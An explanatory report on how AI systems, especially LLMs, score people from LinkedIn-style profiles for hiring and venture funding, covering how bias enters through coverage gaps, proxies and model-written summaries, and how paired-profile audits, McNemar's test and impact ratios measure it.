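# Bias and fairness when AI systems score people from online professional profiles for hiring or funding

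## What does it mean to score a person from an online profile, and what counts as bias?

Profile scoring is the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to judge a person from their profile. A profile is a structured self-description of someone's education, work, skills and location, such as a LinkedIn page, a GitHub account or a résumé. The system returns a profile score, which can be a number, a rank or a yes-or-no verdict. Employers use these scores to decide whom to interview, venture capital (VC) firms to decide which start-up founders to meet, and a handful of grant-makers to sort applicants. The system is now often a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which reads ordinary text and follows written instructions (a "prompt").

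Bias in these scores matters because one model can screen thousands of people whom no human ever looks at. The word "bias" covers several different faults, which are easier to tell apart once you know how a profile is turned into a decision.

### From LinkedIn page to verdict

*Automating Venture Capital* (Ozince and Ihlamur, 2024) describes one scoring system in unusual detail, including the wording of its prompts. The researchers tried to predict which founders would succeed, using only what an investor could have known beforehand. They started with 1,022 successful and 2,694 unsuccessful founders in the United States who had started companies in 2010 or later. Founders counted as successful if their company had gone public at a valuation above $500 million, sold for more than that, or raised more than that and was still operating. From these, they randomly drew 150 successful and 150 unsuccessful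 founders, skipping anyone whose LinkedIn data was missing or garbled.

In the next step, parsing, ordinary code turned each founder's highest degree into a number from 0 to 3 and sorted fields of study into ten categories. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model, wrote a summary of each founder: location, universities with their world rankings, jobs held before the company began, total years of work, and earlier start-ups. The opening sentence was supposed to give the founder's name and location. But the sample summary GPT-4o was given to imitate also introduces its subject as "a male", so sex could enter the record even though nobody had asked for it.

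Using the summaries, GPT-4o then placed each founder on one of ten levels, from newcomers to people who had repeatedly sold companies for over $100 million, following a prompt to imagine three VC analysts arguing until they agreed. It also assigned each founder one or more of twenty "personas" and answered 23 yes-or-no questions, including whether the founder had graduated from one of the world's top 50 universities, had attended a university outside the United States, or had started the company before turning 30. GPT-4o had instructions to estimate age from graduation dates.

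GPT-4o proposed the personas from an older list and fifty of the summaries, including "Female founder with notable achievements in male-dominated industries", which had no male counterpart. Ozince and Ihlamur deliberately kept it as a warning about letting models design their own criteria. Six founders received the label and one of them had succeeded. That is far too few cases to learn anything from, but a statistical model will still use the label as an input.

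Three conventional statistical models made the final predictions, using GPT-4o's answers as input. They were trained on 240 founders and tested on groups of 30. In a test group with 15 successes and 15 failures, the best model picked 17 founders, 12 of whom were successes. In a group with two successes and 28 failures, the best model picked both successes but also nine failures. The share of correct picks fell largely because the second group had a lower base rate, the share of all candidates who would succeed. Real investors face a base rate much closer to the second group's, and if anything two in 30 is too high when success means a $500 million company.

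Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o was given the names of founders and their companies, and its training data may well have included how some of those companies turned out. VCBench, a later public test of founder prediction, uses anonymised profiles for this reason.

The experiment stops at the prediction, but a working firm uses the scores to rank people and sets a cut-off, the score or rank below which it does not consider a person further. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 practitioners, held between May and December 2025, at VC firms that already used AI heavily. Most of the data-driven firms among them ran scoring and ranking models with explicit thresholds for human review. One firm's system took in about a thousand start-up leads a week and forwarded a few dozen. Another firm estimated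 that only the top 5 to 7% of teams got a partner's direct attention.

Humans still made the investment decision at nearly all of these firms. One exception considered a deal only when its model also recommended it, and the other invested entirely by algorithm. But human review protects only the people who score above the cut-off, so a firm can truthfully say that its partners make every investment decision even when software makes most of the rejections.

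Since the 2024 experiment, firms have started to combine LinkedIn pages with pitch decks, call transcripts, news and the behaviour of other investors, and to show the result as a "founder card" with tags and scores. Some firms award points for seniority, earlier company sales or well-regarded backers. Others deliberately give less weight to education, and one ignores founders' characteristics because it considers them too noisy. So two firms can judge the same founder quite differently before either has spoken to her. Some founders now rewrite their profiles around the keywords they think the systems favour.

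Screening has also become faster. In *Generative AI-powered venture screening*, Vismara, Latifi and colleagues ran an LLM agent, a model that plans its own steps and queries files and databases, on 61,814 young companies in the records of Freigeist Capital, a German VC firm. They estimated that the agent was 537 times as fast as a human analyst, or about 13 seconds per company, assuming the analyst would take two hours. They measured quality by how cleanly the companies fell into categories, so the result is little evidence that the agent can identify which companies will succeed. The agent also sorted companies rather than founders. Still, at this speed, a firm has little reason to limit how many companies it screens.

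### Applicants and strangers, products and chatbots

These systems score both people who have applied for a job or funding and people who don't know that anyone is looking at them. When an employer screens applicants, it has a list of everyone who applied, so an auditor can compare those who got through with those who did not. When a recruiter or investor searches for people who never applied (the trade calls this "sourcing"), the pool is whoever the databases cover. People who are passed over in this search get no rejection, and most will never learn that they were scored.

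Whether the data covers a person at all is therefore a separate fairness question. The VC firms that Hellmann and colleagues studied buy data from companies such as Harmonic, PitchBook and Crunchbase, add company registries and scraped web pages, and watch for signals such as a new incorporation or a burst of activity on GitHub. A programmer whose code is in an employer's private repository produces no such signal. Several interviewees worried that the filters would exclude founders with unusual backgrounds or few connections.

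The other distinction is whether the tool is a vendor product or built in-house. With a vendor product, one company, the provider, builds the system, and another, the deployer, uses it to make decisions. The deployer may be able to set filters without seeing how the system calculates the score. One such product is Eightfold's Match Score, which employers use to rank applicants, according to the lawsuit described in ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026). Many small and mid-sized VC firms use vendor products, while some larger or more technical firms build their own systems.

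A recruiter can also paste sixty LinkedIn pages into a general chatbot and ask for the best ten. She writes the criteria herself, perhaps in a single sentence, and may word them differently the next week. The model has to interpret anything she leaves vague, such as "strong background". Unless she keeps the prompt, nobody can later repeat the exercise to check whether it was fair. A vendor's product is easier to test because it usually stays the same from one day to the next.

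### How common is it?

The most cautious figures for hiring come from a December 2025 survey by SHRM, the American professional association for human resources (HR) staff, of its research panel. In the survey, 39% of respondents said their organisation used AI in HR, and 27% said it used AI in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR. (The report gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.) The 27% is best read as an upper limit on profile scoring within this sample, because recruiting also includes scheduling interviews and placing job adverts.

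Companies that sell résumé services report much higher numbers. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions, based on a March 2026 poll of 1,000 American HR employees. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), apparently about the same poll, adds that 65% of hiring managers said AI rejects applicants before a human sees them. In a Resume Genius poll of 1,500 American hiring managers and hiring team members, 58% used AI to screen résumés.

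Part of the gap may come from how the question was worded. SHRM asked whether the HR function had adopted AI, and a manager who consults a chatbot on her own might say no to that but yes to a question about her own habits. SHRM's figure seems the safer guide, although its data are unweighted and come from its own panel. The figure also does not separate vendor products from general chatbots, which need different safeguards. As a rough indication of how screening compares with sourcing, CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports that 35% of the hiring managers who answered used AI to screen or rank applications and 32% used it to find candidates.

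No researcher or official body seems to have counted how many VC firms score founders. The interviews by Hellmann and colleagues show how advanced firms work, but not how many there are. The remaining evidence comes from vendors' surveys. Visible (2026), which sells software to investors, found that 57% of firms used AI regularly or as a core part of their operations. 30% named investment decisions as the area where AI had made the most difference, and 27% named finding deals. According to a blog post by WorkClaw, another vendor, a survey of 275 private-capital professionals by the software company Affinity found that the use of AI for investment decisions rose from 13% to 28% in a year. Both samples probably overrepresent firms that readily buy software.

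Grant-makers are well behind employers in using AI to assess applicants. Mika (2025), in *Will AI soon be reviewing your grant applications?*, reports a survey of 529 American foundations by Candid, a nonprofit that collects data on the sector. Only 1% used generative AI to screen applicants or help decide whom to fund. Another 3% expected to do so within a few years, and 19% said maybe. Foundations use AI more widely for other work. Smith Arrillaga, Grundhoefer and Im (2025), in *AI With Purpose*, surveyed 215 foundation leaders in spring 2025 and found almost two-thirds using it, mainly for internal productivity and communications.

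Public and private funders of scientific research similarly tend to limit AI to supporting tasks. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), which draws on work with 13 funders, found that AI was mostly confined to preparing and supporting peer review, for example by matching proposals to reviewers. One of its case studies, from the 'la Caixa' Foundation, involves AI scoring proposals before review. DORA (2026), an initiative to reform research assessment, heard from over 40 funder representatives in March 2026 that most prohibit AI in scientific triage and several use it for administrative matching.

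### What counts as bias

The term "disparate treatment" comes from American discrimination law but is useful well outside it. It means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as sex, race or age. An LLM does this if it gives the same résumé 84 points when the name at the top is Daniel and 79 when it is Danielle.

Disparate impact means that a neutral rule selects one group at a substantially lower rate than another. For example, a firm that rejects every applicant with a career break of more than a year might reject far more mothers than fathers.

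A proxy is a detail that is not itself a protected trait but is correlated with one, as graduation year is with age. Proxies are awkward to handle because they often carry real information that an investor could reasonably want. In Ozince and Ihlamur's sample, 62% of the founders from top-50 universities had succeeded, against 42% of the rest. Half the sample were successes by design, so these percentages are not founders' actual chances of success. But who gets into a top-50 university depends partly on family income and country of birth, and raising over $500 million was one of the study's definitions of success. If investors have long preferred graduates of famous universities, some of that 20-point gap reflects their preference.

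A gap between two groups' average scores does not by itself establish that a model is biased. Suppose a model gives the men who applied for an engineering job an average score of 70 and the women 66. The men may have had more relevant experience, and the model may give identical scores to a man and a woman with identical records. Averages depend heavily on who applies. If an employer ran a successful campaign to attract women at the start of their careers, the women's average could fall even if the model did not change.

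Such an explanation doesn't clear the employer either. If years of experience do little to predict performance in the job, the criterion keeps women from getting interviews for no good reason, however evenly the model applies it. Evidence about the job is needed to tell whether this is so, because the average can't show it.

Equal average scores don't prove that a model is unbiased either. Suppose men and women both average 70, but the women who applied had stronger records and would have averaged 74 under men's names. The model has lowered the women's average by four points, but comparing the two averages doesn't reveal this. Errors can also cancel out. A model that scores women too low for engineering jobs and too high for nursing jobs may look balanced when all jobs are combined.

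The cut-off can also determine which group is favored, even when both have the same average score. For example, two groups of 1,000 applicants might each have bell-shaped scores averaging 60, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points in the first group and 10 in the second. With a cut-off of 80, about 91 people from the first group and 23 from the second would get through. Lowering the cut-off to 50 would favor the second group, with about 841 people getting through compared with 748 from the first.

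## How does bias get into a profile score, even without the name?

A model that gives Danielle a lower score than Daniel can still favour one group after their names are deleted. Some people have no profile or a nearly empty one, and the details in a full profile often reveal a person's sex, age or ethnicity. Bias can also arise when one model summarises the profile and another scores the summary.

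### Who has a profile, and what is in it

American LinkedIn users differ from other Americans mainly in education and income. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 American adults between January and June 2026 and found that 51% of college graduates used LinkedIn, compared with 13% of people with a high school education or less. Usage was 45% among people with incomes of $100,000 or more and 18% among those below $30,000. It was also lower in rural areas (20%) than in cities (34%). Men and women used it at similar rates (32% and 30%). So a recruiter who searches LinkedIn for candidates misses most people without a degree before any model scores anyone.

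Coverage also varies by occupation. In *Multidimensional Skills on LinkedIn Profiles*, Dorn, Schoner and colleagues (2025) compared 8.85 million American graduates' profiles from 2019 with census data. The profiles included too few people in education and health care, and too many in management, finance, IT and the media.

Differences between countries are harder to establish. Revelio Labs, which supplied those profiles, weights its data by occupation and country to correct for uneven coverage. Weighting can correct statistics, but people without profiles still won't appear in a recruiter's search results. Women are scarcer than men on LinkedIn in parts of Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. *Monitoring Gender Gaps via LinkedIn Advertising Estimates* (2023) found that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among LinkedIn users in Italy compared with official employment figures, but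 that the site's gender gaps largely matched those in the labour market.

Many of the people who do appear have very little in their records. People Data Labs' *Resume Stats* describes 812 million LinkedIn-linked records that the company sells for uses including candidate search and "investment sourcing". About 72% of these records list any work experience, 45% any education, 25% any skills and 20% a summary. Only 0.1% include a GitHub account. Some fields may be blank because the vendor failed to collect what the person wrote.

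An empty profile field is ambiguous. In *VCBench*, the public test of founder prediction, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) point out that a blank under "acquisitions" can mean that a founder never sold a company or that nobody recorded the sale. They filled gaps from a second database where the match was clear, and excluded founders who had no job record left after cleaning. Excluding them is reasonable in a research dataset, but a VC firm that did the same would be rejecting those founders.

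Systems handle blanks differently. A conventional statistical model needs a value for everyone, so a programmer has to choose zero, the average or a code for "missing". An LLM reads a text in which the item doesn't appear, and interprets the gap itself unless the prompt specifies how to treat it. If the prompt requires a yes or no, as Ozince and Ihlamur's question about top-50 universities did, a blank education section will probably produce a no.

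In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) showed nine models pairs of résumés that were identical except that one had an extra section on community activities and interests. When the models had to pick a winner, they chose the fuller résumé 59 to 65% of the time, depending on what the section contained. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of pairs. So leaving out an optional section may matter little until a system has to rank people who are nearly equal, which is common near a cut-off.

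### How men and women describe themselves

Women list fewer skills than men, and the gap grows with age. Dorn and colleagues found a gap of half a skill at ages 23 to 26 and about three skills by the early forties, when the average profile listed roughly 20. LinkedIn's own older analysis of 141 million American profiles, reported in Quartz's *The simple damning difference between women and men's profiles on LinkedIn*, found that women listed 11% fewer skills and tended to write shorter summaries.

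One explanation is modesty in how people describe themselves. According to WIA Report's *The Gender Gap in Self-Reported Leadership Skills on LinkedIn* (2025), Alan Benson of the University of Minnesota studied about 13 million American profiles and found women 16% less likely than men to list leadership skills, after controlling for occupation and company.

Dorn and colleagues instead favour the explanation that mothers work fewer hours and so build up skills more slowly. The gap was just as large among people who had recently changed employers, so stale profiles don't seem to be the cause. Differences in occupation explained the gap up to age 28 but not afterwards. When the researchers used census data to estimate what would happen if motherhood did not reduce working hours, the gap almost disappeared. But LinkedIn doesn't record who has children, so this estimate is based on comparing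 groups of similar age, education and region rather than individual mothers.

If women list fewer skills out of modesty, a score that rewards long skill lists underrates them. If they list fewer because they have had less time to build skills, the score partly reflects ability, but using it will still mean fewer mothers are selected.

*Gender Gaps in Online Social Connectivity, Promotion and Relocation Reports on LinkedIn* (2023), which covered almost 10 million IT workers in Britain and the United States, found that women were more likely than men to have reported a recent promotion, so women do not undersell themselves on every measure. The difference may arise because high-achieving women are especially likely to join LinkedIn.

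### Details that give a group away

Education dates and career gaps in a profile carry information about age and sex. Dorn and colleagues estimated age by assuming that people were 18 when they finished high school or started their first degree, and 24 when they started graduate study. They also found that women were considerably more likely to have spent long periods out of work since college, which makes a career gap a proxy for sex.

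Other ordinary profile details can also act as proxies. A university can reveal the country where someone grew up, and a degree from a women's college also indicates their sex. A home address can be a proxy for income or ethnicity. The data a firm buys may also list sex directly, and deleting the name does little if that field stays. Revelio Labs infers sex from names, and 70% of People Data Labs' records have a "sex" field.

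Sometimes the other details in a profile identify the person. For VCBench, Chen and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, to identify 300 successful founders from their records. It identified 77% of them from education and job histories that had not yet been anonymised. After the team removed names, employers, universities, locations and exact dates, Gemini still identified 15%. DeepSeek-R1, without web search, identified 17% before anonymisation and about 1% after. These founders were prominent, and small-scale tests suggested that unsuccessful founders were about a third as likely to be recognised.

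For most applicants, bias depends on whether a model can tell which group they belong to. Tan, Khoo and colleagues tested this in March 2026, in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, using résumés for 100 real job adverts in Singapore. For each advert, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one résumé with no name or personal interests, then made 40 copies, adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. One copy might list Mandarin and Hokkien, while another might list volunteering at a mosque. Some hobbies signalled gender, such as building custom PCs for men and baking pastries for women. Everything related to the job stayed the same.

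Models identified the groups almost perfectly, as measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false identifications. Across the models tested, F1 was between 0.93 and 1.00 for ethnicity and between 0.91 and 0.98 for gender. In a closer test of Gemini 3 Flash, languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity but revealed nothing about gender, for which F1 was 0.47. Adding school activities raised the gender score to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98. Human volunteers who saw all the details did about as well as the models.

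Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so they never tested whether the other details reveal ethnicity on their own. Their results therefore don't show whether deleting the name and languages is enough. Chen and Xiao set out to fill this gap in September 2026. They wrote 20 résumés for four professional occupations in Sydney, with salaries of 100,000 to 120,000 Australian dollars, and made 31 versions of each. Every version listed English as the only language. One version had no cues, and the other 30 had a paragraph on community involvement, activities and interests that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. The cues came in three strengths, from explicit to subtle, with two differently worded paragraphs for each combination of background and strength.

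The nine models were fairly small (8 to 36 billion parameters) and open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Each model read one résumé at a time, with no job description, and either chose one of the five groups or answered that the group was unclear. Overall, the models chose the intended group 76% of the time. With explicit cues, every model was right every time. With subtle cues, the best model was right 69% of the time and the worst 9%, which is worse than guessing at random among the five groups. Even with subtle cues, the models tended to choose a group rather than answer that it was unclear.

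Signs of ethnicity are harder to remove from prose than from a form. Software can delete a "languages" field by rule, but a sentence about coaching a local team may contain both a sign of ethnicity and a reason to hire the person.

### From recognising a group to scoring it differently

A model that can identify a group when asked does not necessarily use that information when it scores, and a model can give a group lower scores without identifying it.

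An LLM learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, and picks up which words tend to occur together, including which hobbies and languages appear near descriptions of successful people. It also produces a score by predicting the next word, so any word in the profile can shift the score slightly. This can lower a Malay applicant's score without a separate step in which the model identifies the applicant as Malay and deducts points. Such associations are also hard to find by asking the model about them. Tan and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues (2024), who show that models can pass explicit tests of fairness and still reveal biases in indirect ones.

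Only testing the decisions can show whether the cues affect them, and the two résumé studies got different results. Tan and colleagues had 18 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, judge the Singapore résumés in two ways. In the first, a model compared each altered résumé with the original and could declare a tie. In the second, it scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers recorded how often each group had at least one résumé with the top score for a job. Since the qualifications were identical, every group should have had a top-scoring résumé for every job. On average, a group had one for only about 30% of jobs.

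The gap between the best- and worst-treated groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points in both tests. Résumés with Chinese male cues ranked highest most often. Résumés with Indian cues did worst in the direct comparisons, and those with Malay female cues did worst in the scoring. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups when models gave scores, but Indian and Malay women ranked above men from the same groups in direct comparisons. The 18 models ranked the groups in a fairly similar order.

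Some of these details may be relevant to the job. Robotics club, for example, might well count in favour of an engineer. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this, but found a similar ranking in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. When they changed only the stated language, the Chinese version won most often in all four models they tested, although none of the adverts required a language. This is fairly good evidence that job relevance doesn't explain the rankings, but it isn't conclusive, because Mandarin can be useful at work in Singapore even when an advert doesn't mention it.

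Chen and Xiao found no detectable effect on scores. When the models rated the Sydney résumés from 0 to 100 against the job description, any common difference between the minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points. Most models recommended every candidate for the shortlist. The share of top scores varied between groups, but the margins of error were wide and the order of the groups changed from model to model.

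When one of their tests forced models to choose a winner, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first. One comparison seemed to show severe discrimination, with a selection rate only 39% as high as that of the Anglo versions, but the gap vanished once the models could declare a tie. Tan and colleagues had allowed ties and shown each pair in both orders, so this problem does not explain their result.

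The Sydney result doesn't show that the models are unbiased either. Every résumé met all the mandatory criteria and 80 to 90% of the desirable ones, so there were no borderline candidates whom a small bias could push off the shortlist. The result also limits only the effect common to the models, so effects that differ between models could still exist and cancel out. The Singapore test used deliberately stereotyped cues and a demanding measure, since a résumé could miss the top score by losing a single point. The studies also differed in country and models, and it isn't clear which difference matters most. Neither study estimates how often bias disadvantages real applicants.

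### When one model writes the summary and another judges it

Many systems, including Ozince and Ihlamur's, work from a model-written summary instead of the original profile. If the name affects the wording of that summary, deleting the name afterwards doesn't undo the effect.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues examined this in *Bias in the Tails* (April 2026), using 982,656 summaries. They built 1,073 American résumés from standard government descriptions of job tasks, matched them with real job adverts, and gave each résumé eight names suggesting a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. Four models from 2024 wrote the summaries: GPT-4o-mini and smaller versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Each summary had three factual sentences followed by one on how well the applicant suited the job. The prompt required neutral pronouns, and almost no summary revealed the name.

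On average, the name made almost no difference. Average length varied by less than one word between groups, positive and negative tone barely changed, and the facts stayed largely accurate whatever the name. The differences were in the fourth sentence, and only in a minority of cases. To find them, the researchers ran each model twice on the same résumé with the same name, which showed how much the wording varied by chance. They set a threshold that only the largest 5% of these chance differences exceeded, and counted how often changing the name produced a difference above it. The rate was close to chance for GPT-4o-mini but clearly higher for the other three models, and pairs involving Hispanic or Asian names were often among the most affected.

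The wording changed most in agency, meaning how far a sentence presents someone as acting on their own initiative. In one example from Llama, an applicant for a chief executive job had "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name. Under a Black man's name, the sentence listed "staff management" and "fiscal accountability". Software for detecting agency rated the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many readers would probably see a much smaller difference, so the software may exaggerate the problem.

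A better test is whether the wording changes a decision. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma rate applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10, using the résumé, the fourth sentence alone or the full summary. The table gives the results for summaries written by Gemma. The flip columns show the share of all pairs of names for which the same résumé reached a cut-off of 6 under one name but not the other.

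| What the judge read | Flips, GPT-4o-mini as judge | Flips, Gemma as judge | Scores 2+ points apart, GPT-4o-mini | Scores 2+ points apart, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| Full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% | 5.9% | 8.3% |

Some groups scored consistently higher than others when the judges read the résumés. When the judges read only the fourth sentence, these differences disappeared or became negligible, but individual scores became much less stable. With the full summary, which is the most realistic case, flips became rarer with GPT-4o-mini as judge and more common with Gemma.

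An audit that compares group averages would miss this instability. Suppose that changing a man's name to a woman's on 1,000 résumés leaves 900 scores unchanged, raises 50 from 5 to 7 and lowers 50 from 7 to 5. The average stays the same, and so does the number of people who pass a cut-off of 6, but 100 decisions have changed because of the name. To find them, an auditor has to compare each résumé's scores under different names.

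Not all of this instability comes from the name. Of the cases where changing the name produced an extreme difference in wording, 72 to 88% also varied that much when Nghiem and colleagues ran the model twice with the same name.

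## How is bias in a profile score measured?

The standard method is the paired-profile test, in which a researcher has the same profile scored twice with one detail changed, usually the name. Economists developed it to study human employers and called it a correspondence audit. In the best-known example, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The résumés were otherwise equivalent, so qualifications could not explain the gap.

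The same paired-profile test works on a language model and costs much less per application. But the result can depend on the names, the wording of the question and the cut-off. The test also can't show whether the model judges candidates well.

### Building the pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, followed the economists' design closely. They took 6,007 entry-level American job adverts and wrote four fictitious candidates for each, with education and work histories suited to the advert's location and industry. They made two copies of each profile, one with a distinctively White name and one with a distinctively Black name. Discarding incomplete records left 24,024 pairs. They gave the model one profile at a time and told it to act as an HR manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the candidate a phone interview.

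The base profiles should include borderline candidates, which Chen and Xiao's Sydney study lacked. The rest of the profile must also fit the new name. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues started from real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, so they had to change pronouns and titles and remove mentions of a husband or wife. They also replaced each applicant's college, a possible proxy for sex or race, with one of three large, diverse Texas universities.

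A finding of no bias is informative only if the names signal the intended group to the model. Gaebler and colleagues checked this by asking eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, to state each applicant's race and gender. The answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) used 36 names generated by GPT-4o in a test of start-up funding but did not check how people or the tested models interpreted them. Even a well-chosen name can suggest social class as well as race, so a difference in scores between two names may not be due to race alone.

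Finally, the researcher repeats the calls, because a model may score the same profile differently each time. Facchini ran each of 216 founder profiles 25 times per model. Random variation differs greatly between systems. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) gave the same nameless résumés to free chatbots six times each. Scores from the fast versions of Grok and Copilot hardly varied, but on one résumé the standard deviation of the slower Gemini version's scores was 29.5% of their average. The researcher should also record the date and exact model version, because the result may no longer hold if the provider changes the model.

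### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 pairs, with a man's name on one copy and a woman's on the other, and the model answers yes or no. In most pairs, both copies get the same answer. Only the pairs that disagree contribute to a gap between men and women. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the man gets a yes, c the number in which only the woman does, and n the total number of pairs. The gap between the two selection rates is:

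gap = (b − c) / n

If b is 240 and c is 160, the gap is 80 / 10,000, or 0.8 percentage points in favour of men.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily have produced this. If the model favoured neither sex, each of the 400 disagreements would be like a coin toss. Tossing a coin 400 times gives 200 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so 240 would be very unusual. The test expresses this as a single number, chi-squared:

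χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 79² / 400 ≈ 15.6

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 in 5% of tests, and above 15.6 in fewer than 1 in 10,000.

The same gap would be weak evidence if the model's decisions often differed within pairs in both directions. With b at 2,040 and c at 1,960, the gap is still 0.8 points, but chi-squared is only about 1.6, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about one time in five. An auditor should therefore report b and c as well as the gap. The two counts also show how often the decisions within a pair differ. In the first example, they differ in 4% of pairs, which is five times the gap.

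Gao and colleagues report that GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, returned yes for only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named candidate in 443. The yes rate was therefore 2.12 percentage points higher for White-named candidates, and the answers differed within 5.8% of pairs.

If the model gives a number instead of a yes or no, auditors usually report Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But values of d are comparable only if they use the same kind of standard deviation. Gaebler and colleagues used the spread of scores across different applicants. Webster analysed each résumé separately, so the spread came only from changes of name and repeated runs. If a chatbot gives a résumé almost the same score every time, a difference of a few points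 can produce a very large d, which helps explain how Webster could report a d of 6.9 for one chatbot's penalty against White men.

Auditors also need to allow for the number of comparisons they make. With 36 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, an unbiased model would produce about two false alarms on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. When Gao and colleagues applied it to the racial gaps of 14 models, two of the gaps were no longer statistically significant.

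### Why extra calls can't replace extra names

Calling a model a thousand times with the name Jamal shows very precisely how it scores people with that name, but much less about how it scores Black men in general, because the model may associate the name with a celebrity or a profession. A statistical test that counts every call as separate evidence will therefore understate the uncertainty about how the model scores Black men.

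The standard error, the typical size of the error in an estimate, shows how much this matters. Suppose the auditor uses k names for a group and makes m calls with each. If σ_name is the spread between names and σ_call the spread between repeated calls, the standard error of the group's average score is given by:

(standard error)² = σ_name² / k + σ_call² / (k × m)

Suppose the spread is 2 points between names and 5 points between calls. With three names and 100 calls each, the standard error is 1.19 points. Making 10,000 calls with each name reduces it only to 1.16. Spreading the original 300 calls over 30 names, with ten calls each, reduces it to 0.47.

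Facchini therefore tested the effects of gender and origin by comparing names rather than calls. With calls as the unit of analysis, each run had a more than 99% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. But each of the six origin groups had only three male and three female names, which Facchini lists as a limitation. Gao and colleagues accounted for four pairs sharing each job advert, but not for the repeated use of the same names.

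*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a study of the brands that chatbots recommend, also warns that repeated queries to one model are not independent observations. For AI tests in general, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all questions of that kind, which is harder to estimate. NIST, the US standards institute that published the work, notes in its announcement, *New Report*, that two models can differ reliably on the fixed set without differing reliably in general. The names used in an audit are like the fixed set of questions. Keller and colleagues recommend mixed models, which separately estimate the variation between items and between repeated runs.

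### How a cut-off magnifies a small gap

Auditors of hiring tools often report an impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. (Its legal status is a separate question, which the section on United States law covers.)

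The same gap in selection rates can give very different ratios. In the example with 240 and 160 disagreements, suppose the model selected both candidates in another 5,000 pairs. Men's selection rate would be 52.4% and women's 51.6%, a ratio of 0.98. If the model never selected both, the rates would be 2.4% and 1.6%, a ratio of 0.67. The gap is 0.8 percentage points either way, but in the second, stricter process a woman's chance of selection is a third lower than a man's.

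Scores behave similarly. Suppose two groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and their averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations (d = 0.2), which counts as small. The table shows the effect of raising the cut-off.

| Favoured group selected | Other group selected | Gap in percentage points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.1% | 7.9 | 0.84 |
| 20% | 14.9% | 5.1 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 3.1 | 0.69 |
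| 5% | 3.3% | 1.7 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.4 | 0.58 |

As selection gets stricter, the gap between groups' selection rates shrinks in percentage points, but the ratio between them gets worse. An audit at a lenient cut-off can therefore pass a model that would fail at the cut-off a firm uses. The VC firm that gave only the top 5 to 7% of teams a partner's direct attention would be near the bottom of this table.

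An impact ratio can depend on which score counts as a pass. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real teaching applicants from 1 to 5 and calculated impact ratios at three cut-offs. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. With a cut-off of 4, White applicants passed more often, and with a cut-off of 3, the rates were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, so the reversal may be partly chance, but someone who reported only one cut-off could have reached any of these conclusions.

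### Rating one at a time or ranking side by side

A model can rate each profile separately or rank several together. Lukk (July 2026) reported in *FairFund-Bench* that this choice can change which group a model favours. The benchmark contains 600 invented requests for help with rent, medical bills or education costs. Lukk used names from a validated database to signal that each requester was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, and tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

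When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants ranked 0.067 positions below White claimants. Hispanic claimants ranked 0.044 positions below, although the margin of error just included zero, and Black claimants ranked about the same as White claimants. So the reversal was clear only for Asian claimants, and it was tiny, equivalent to one claimant in 15 falling by one place.

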